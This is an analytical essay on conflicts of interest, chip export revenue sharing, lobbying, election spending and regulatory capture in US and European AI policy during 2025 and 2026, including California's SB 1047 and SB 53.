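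Michael could legally own the stake, but taking a substantial part in the xAI agreements would have been illegal unless he had a waiver or an exemption applied. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. The Pentagon says Michael is "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations", but it didn't answer detailed questions. A record of which meetings he attended would help settle whether he complied. This case is closer to model safety than Trump's Nvidia shares are, because choosing Grok involved judging whether it was safe and reliable enough for military staff. Michael sold the stake before the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but he held a competitor's shares during the first months of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

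Lutnick promised before his confirmation to sell his stake in Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm he had run for decades, and to stay out of decisions that could affect it. He completed the sale in October 2025. Trusts controlled by his son Brandon and other entities, including trusts for Lutnick's adult children, took over the firm. His disclosure for 2025 lists about $192 million in distributions from Cantor partnerships, described as tax distributions that his ethics agreement allowed.

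Critics point out that Cantor held about 1.8 million Nvidia shares in June 2026, then worth $362 million. Cantor says it holds them mainly for swaps, in which a client receives the gain or bears the loss on a share without owning it. The firm buys the shares so it can pay the client if the price rises. If its shares match its swaps, Cantor earns a fee and neither gains nor loses when Nvidia's share price changes, so the $362 million greatly overstates the family's financial interest in Nvidia.

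Cantor's business in Southeast Asia is a more serious conflict. The *New York Times* reported that the firm has done business with data centre companies there that serve Chinese customers. Cantor has an indirect stake in one of them, Bitdeer, which is building a data centre in Malaysia. Lutnick's department writes the export rules that could cut off these companies' supply of chips. Section 208 doesn't count the interests of adult children, so he could take part in decisions that make his sons richer without breaking it. However, separate ethics rules tell officials to avoid appearing to favour relatives. Ethics experts told the *Washington Post* that there is no evidence of a violation.

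David Sacks, a venture capitalist before he became the White House's AI czar, received two conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency. The White House reasoned that he had sold, or was selling, most of the relevant holdings and that the rest were small relative to his wealth. The *New York Times* later counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the accusation of a conflict false and said that government service had cost him money.

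A waiver lets an official legally take part in a decision, but the official can still profit from that decision. Judging a conflict of interest by the investment's share of the official's total wealth also favours the very rich. For someone with $1 billion, a 1% holding is $10 million, enough to tempt most people. Still, Sacks had made his career investing in technology, and technology investors usually believe in rapid development before they enter government. His support for light regulation would therefore be poor evidence that his remaining investments influenced him.

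### The government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*. When he allowed H200 sales in December, the government's share rose to 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

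The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained why a lawsuit was unlikely. The companies' shareholders might sue, but they might also prefer part of the Chinese revenue to none.

Taking a share of chip sales could change how officials judge a risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence would let Nvidia sell $10 billion of chips and cause an expected $2 billion of damage to US security. An official who considered only security would refuse the licence, but one who also counted the government's $2.5 billion share would approve it. The money would arrive soon and in a known amount, while the damage would come later, if at all, and officials would disagree about its size.

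The share can also be defended as a charge for risk, but only if officials base the percentage on an estimate of the harm an export does to others. A charge equal to that harm would stop every sale worth less than the damage it causes. Trump settled for 15% after bargaining with Huang, which suggests that he was looking for the highest share Nvidia would accept.

The $2.5 billion in the example is about 0.05% of the federal government's annual revenue, so a need for money is unlikely to have driven the policy. In July 2025, the administration had also said it would allow H20 sales again, before it announced the 15% share in August. The share could still matter politically, because a president can present the payments as a good deal for taxpayers, and cancelling the licences would mean giving them up.

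In November 2026 the administration announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train AI models. The limits could reduce Nvidia's sales, lower the value of Trump's shares and hurt companies that do business with Cantor. They show that these interests don't decide every case, but the administration was under unusual pressure at the time, with lawmakers asking about Huang and Democrats about to take control of Congress.

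The new limits may increase the government's revenue. The Treasury gets no share of the revenue when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it collects 25% when the company buys H200s under licence. Ending these rentals may lead some customers to buy H200s instead. If security was the main concern, we'd expect the government to refuse some H200 licences as well, since those chips would be inside China and harder to monitor than chips in Malaysia.

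### Shares in 41 companies

The federal government also owns, or has agreed to acquire, stakes in many businesses. The Cato Institute counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports 43 deals worth around $30 billion. Counts differ partly because Cato leaves out deals by the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress had already authorised to buy shares (The National, *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?*, 2026). Some of the announced deals are still preliminary.

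The government's largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company, and Mint put the stake's value at roughly $41 billion, down from $61 billion. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia too, but worried about legal problems such as charges of insider trading. None of the stakes in these accounts is in a frontier developer.

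Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a referee and now has "a personal stake in the teams". The government partly owns Intel, so an official who decides on export licences for Nvidia or AMD is deciding on Intel's competitors. As a shareholder, the government would gain from favouring Intel, or from any policy that raises demand for chips generally.

Ownership could also make the government stricter. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official quoted in the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, thinks the stakes could give leverage to a future president "who wants to seriously regulate this industry". The government can already veto some decisions at U.S. Steel through a special "golden share". A similar share in an AI developer could let the government stop a dangerous release, though officials would have to be willing to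 reduce the value of their own investment.

### Chip exports and model safety

Nearly all of these conflicts involve chips. Letting Nvidia sell H200s to China directly affects its revenue, while holding back one AI model affects Nvidia shareholders only if the developer then buys fewer chips. Developers order chips years ahead and share them among many models, so the effect of a single delay would probably be too small to notice. Under section 208, an official with Nvidia shares could probably take part in a decision to hold back a model, because the effect on those shares wouldn't be direct and predictable.

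The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits this reasoning. Trump approved it even though it threatened Anthropic's business and therefore Amazon's investments in the company. His accounts had bought Amazon shares the year before. His possible loss was too small to show that he put security ahead of money, but a wish to protect his portfolio can't explain the order.

A general slowdown, by contrast, would affect every company that supplies the AI industry. On the Monday after Dario Amodei published his essay in September, shares in Micron, Dell and GE Vernova fell along with the rest of the AI sector. NDTV reported that Trump's accounts had traded in all three. His sons Eric and Donald Jr. have also invested in AI and data centre businesses, and the family's media company has announced a merger with a nuclear fusion company that hopes to meet growing demand for electricity. If a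 slowdown lowered AI shares by 20%, Trump's Nvidia holding would lose $11.6 million, based on the top estimate of its value at the end of 2025, and the government's Intel stake could lose about $8 billion.

When Trump calls the case for a slowdown a hoax, he is protecting his own investments, his family's businesses and the government's portfolio, whether or not he has them in mind. A president without investments would also want economic growth and the taxes it brings, and no comparison can show how much each motive influences him.

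Congress offers more cases to compare. More than two dozen members reported trading Nvidia stock in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*, and hundreds of others did not. They all vote on the same bills, and their votes and trades are public. If members with AI shares voted against safety rules more often than colleagues from the same party and similar districts, that would suggest a link between investments and decisions, although belief in AI could lead people both to buy the shares and to oppose the rules. Members who sold their shares between two similar votes would provide a better test, because a lifelong faith in technology couldn't easily explain a change in their votes.

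## Lobbying, election money and the charge that safety warnings serve business

Even members of Congress who own no AI shares hear from the industry's lobbyists and know that its donors can pay for advertisements against them at the next election. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Some accuse AI companies of blocking or weakening safety rules, while others say the companies exaggerate the danger to win strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

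### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report every quarter how much they spent and what they discussed. Most of the 2025 totals below come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

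| Company | 2025, $ million | April to June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The largest companies also lobby on privacy, taxes and online safety, so AI accounts for only part of their spending. Companies that specialise in AI are catching up. Nvidia spent a record $2.15 million between July and September 2026, Anthropic a record $2.11 million and OpenAI a record $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' total at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to only $5.79 million.

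Lobbying is cheap compared with what a rule can cost a company. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Its total through the third quarter was $5.64 million, about one hour of its average revenue over those nine months. A company with that much money would lobby even if it expected only a small chance of success.

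Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists export controls, military procurement, the company's own supply chain designation, energy and child safety among its lobbying subjects. The company contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Filings don't have to state which side a company took, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the sums spent don't show whether any public decision changed. Anthropic was also fighting two government orders that year, so it would have needed lobbyists even if it had wanted no change in safety law.

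### Influence without payment

For the 2024 RAND-linked study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record informed opinion and can't measure how often the influence succeeded.

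Developers can influence the agenda without saying anything false. If they persuade a committee to spend a year on Chinese competition, it has less time to consider safety tests. Some executives also have an official role in setting the agenda. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

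Policymakers also depend on companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. For example, a legislator who wants a law to cover only the most dangerous models has to define them by computing power, cost or ability, and the people who know most about these work for developers. An honest engineer may suggest a definition that seems natural to her and happens to suit her employer.

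Lobbying also provides jobs for former officials. Mary Croghan, one of Anthropic's lobbyists, previously worked for Republicans in the House and at the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The company has also hired outside firms aligned with each party. Clients pay former officials for their contacts as well as their knowledge of government. In a 2012 study, the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of procedure hadn't changed, so the loss probably reflects the value of the connection. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend a future employer.

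The best evidence that business influence changes rules comes from outside AI. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final text of more than 30 federal rules. Agencies moved their rules towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Businesses may have supplied better technical arguments, so the pattern doesn't prove that agencies served them at the public's expense.

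### The midterm campaigns

AI money entered the November 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest committee opposed to strict rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The committee wants a single national framework that would override state AI laws.

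On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favour safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave it $20 million in February. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later found that the company provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in nine months. Anthropic's funding also contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation.

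NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. The table gives results for some of the races in which these groups and their affiliates spent money.

| Candidate | Money from the AI groups | Result |
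|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York, House primary | $8 million against from Leading the Future, $15 million for from Public First | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado, House | Support from Public First | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina, House | More than $1.6 million from a Public First committee | Won |
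| Darline Graham, South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million from Leading the Future and an allied committee | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina, House | More than $500,000 from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana, House | More than $500,000 from Leading the Future | Lost |

Leading the Future put most of its money behind candidates who were already expected to win, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Backing safe candidates can still make sense for a donor who wants access after the election.

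Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. His defeat is the clearest victory for opponents of regulation, but his supporters at Public First had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI. After the defeat, NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI employees had objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

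Both groups largely withdrew after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by *The Intercept*, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. AI was unpopular by then, and two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said it would do more harm than good. Accepting the industry's help might have lost a candidate more votes than the advertisements could win.

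Nobody can tell from election results alone whether the threat of spending worked. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI alone. If she is right, its greatest success would be deterring lawmakers from introducing bills at all. Opponents of regulation also have an easier task than supporters, because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. But spending money on a candidate doesn't guarantee his support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

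### California's veto and the law that followed

Election money shows what donors wanted, but the text of a law shows what they got. California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced as a state senator in February 2024, was the first major American bill to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. The state's eventual law, SB 53, is much milder:

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
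|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Rule out dangerous capabilities or adopt set safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Oversight | A new state division | A new state board and yearly outside audits | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits possible before any harm | Lawsuits mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

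In July 2024 Anthropic urged Wiener to remove the new division and the power to sue before harm had occurred from SB 1047, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules. Wiener accepted much of this advice. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks.

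Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in risky settings. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. Several Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it, partly because they thought it would harm research and openly available models.

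Newsom's first objection fits badly with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since that bill also covers only models trained with enormous computing power. The difference in how much each bill demanded of companies explains his two decisions better. His preference for the lighter bill could reflect lobbying, a fear that companies would leave the state, or a sincere belief that California should begin with light rules. An expert group he appointed after the veto also recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which became the core of SB 53.

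The industry won further concessions while SB 53 was in the legislature. A July 2025 draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of state rules. The final law partly met this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

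Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. The original version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a similar system on the ground that a central regulator would invite capture, both by AI companies and by doctors, lawyers and teachers seeking to protect their jobs from automation. This is a reasonable worry, but developers could also capture private certifiers if they chose and paid them, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

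Companies have had less success in their campaign to override state laws altogether. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### Europe's delay and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, or by 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

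The executives got much of what they wanted on high-risk uses, but the EU didn't postpone the duties that had begun in August 2025 for companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. The standards were in fact late, so there was a case for some delay even without lobbying. The episode is also weak evidence about frontier safety, because the postponed rules mostly concern particular uses of AI.

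In 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied in Europe against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved that June didn't treat them that way. Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time. The two positions are compatible if he wanted a different kind of rule, but they show that a company can call for regulation in general while opposing a particular rule.

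The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 places even lighter demands on developers than SB 53 does. Trump called it "morally binding", but Truthout's opinion article *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* points out that it has no explicit provision for legal liability. The accord also leaves out the coordination on pace that Amodei had called for less than three weeks earlier.

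This outcome suited companies that wanted to avoid a binding law, and it also suited Nvidia, which opposed a slowdown and signed. But Trump had his own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement. He feared losing ground to China, and an agreement could begin at once, while a law would have to pass the Senate. Signing didn't protect the companies from all scrutiny. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation the next day. If the signatories now cite the accord as a reason to reject binding rules, that would suggest they valued it partly as a substitute for legislation.

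### The charge that warnings keep rivals out

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out their competitors. David Sacks applied the idea to AI in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation the following month, saying that people seeking regulatory capture wanted open models "regulated out of existence".

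FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson joined them after Amodei asked for competitors to be allowed to coordinate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, the leading companies have reason to fear both strong rivals and new entrants.

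In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can profit from slowing down together, and the public also gains because the developers avoid a disaster. But companies that meet to discuss pace could also agree to spend less on research or charge more, which would harm customers. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would be less dangerous if an official attended and the companies published what they had agreed.

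The companies may not need a waiver. Several antitrust experts told Reuters that existing law allows cooperation to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for one. But Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied that quarter on antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors. Its lawyers may have wanted more certainty than Lehane thought necessary, or the protection it sought may have covered more than safety.

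Those making this charge have commercial interests too. Meta released open models, and Sacks had invested in technology companies. Aidan Gomez, who objected that "commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules, co-founded the smaller developer Cohere.

### Who bears the cost of the rules

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to explain as an attempt to crush small competitors, because the law's main duties apply only to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 would also have exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Most startups build products on other companies' models, so neither bill would have covered them.

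A company just above the threshold has more reason to complain. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but closer to 0.01% from Anthropic. This could put a growing challenger at a disadvantage, though it would hardly drive it out of the market. Tougher rules might do so. For instance, a duty to be able to shut down a model is easier to meet for a company that runs it on its own computers than for one that lets anyone download it.

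Anthropic has backed rules that apply to itself, including SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. But SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. The law mainly required its rivals to do the same. SB 1047 would have placed a greater burden on Anthropic by requiring audits, but the company supported it only after legislators had softened the bill along the lines it proposed.

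Export controls fit the charge better. Anthropic has long argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2026 it lobbied on export controls and on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Tighter rules on both would slow Chinese competitors while leaving Anthropic's research largely untouched. They could also keep dangerous capabilities from a hostile government, so a company might support them out of sincere concern about the danger or only because it wanted fewer rivals.

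### Whether the warnings cost anything

Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a model that might endanger the world sounds impressive to potential customers. But Amodei was warning of AI accidents long before he had a product to advertise, having co-written the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while he worked at Google. Academics with nothing to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, give similar warnings. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the warnings for commercial reasons, though it doesn't show that they are correct. Commercial motives could still influence when and how forcefully the company repeats warnings it sincerely believes.

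A better test is whether developers keep warning when it hurts them. Anthropic's statement that Mythos was too dangerous for general release helped to justify the government's order against its models in June. Three months later, shortly before the company's share sale, Amodei warned that AI agents could, in as little as six months, become able to shut down the internet. Another government order at that point could have done the company great damage, so the warning is fairly good evidence that he believes what he said. But the listing succeeded, so the warning may not have been as risky as it looked. Anthropic's shares have not traded long enough to show whether the company would keep warning while their price fell.

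Warnings may also have added to the public hostility that helped defeat the industry's candidates. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as its rivals do. However, HR NEWS attributes most opposition to data centres to electricity bills rather than fear of AI, so a developer can warn of catastrophe without suffering much political damage as a result.

### How both charges can be true of one company

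In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how a rule can have two kinds of supporters. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Marc Andreessen has used the comparison against AI executives who call for regulation. But the same person can sincerely believe in a law and also profit from it.

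Anthropic's record partly fits both charges. It helped weaken SB 1047, endorsed a law that required its rivals to do what it already did, and then spent $40 million to help elect candidates who want stricter rules. Commercial interest or concern about safety could explain all three decisions, although a purely commercial company would have had less reason to fund candidates who might regulate it more tightly.

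OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with a consistent view of the danger. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license powerful models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the federal government, according to Exame. Its revenue grew several times over between May 2023 and March 2025, but a new administration also took office, and companies of every kind adjust their requests to the government in power.

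The two motives would be easier to tell apart if a company supported a law that restricted it more than its rivals. One example would be a limit on using unreleased models to speed up AI research, a practice METR found already under way at Anthropic. The limit would hurt the leading developers most and barely affect a small competitor. If Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied for it without waiting for the other to agree, it would be very hard to argue that the company wanted only to shut out rivals.
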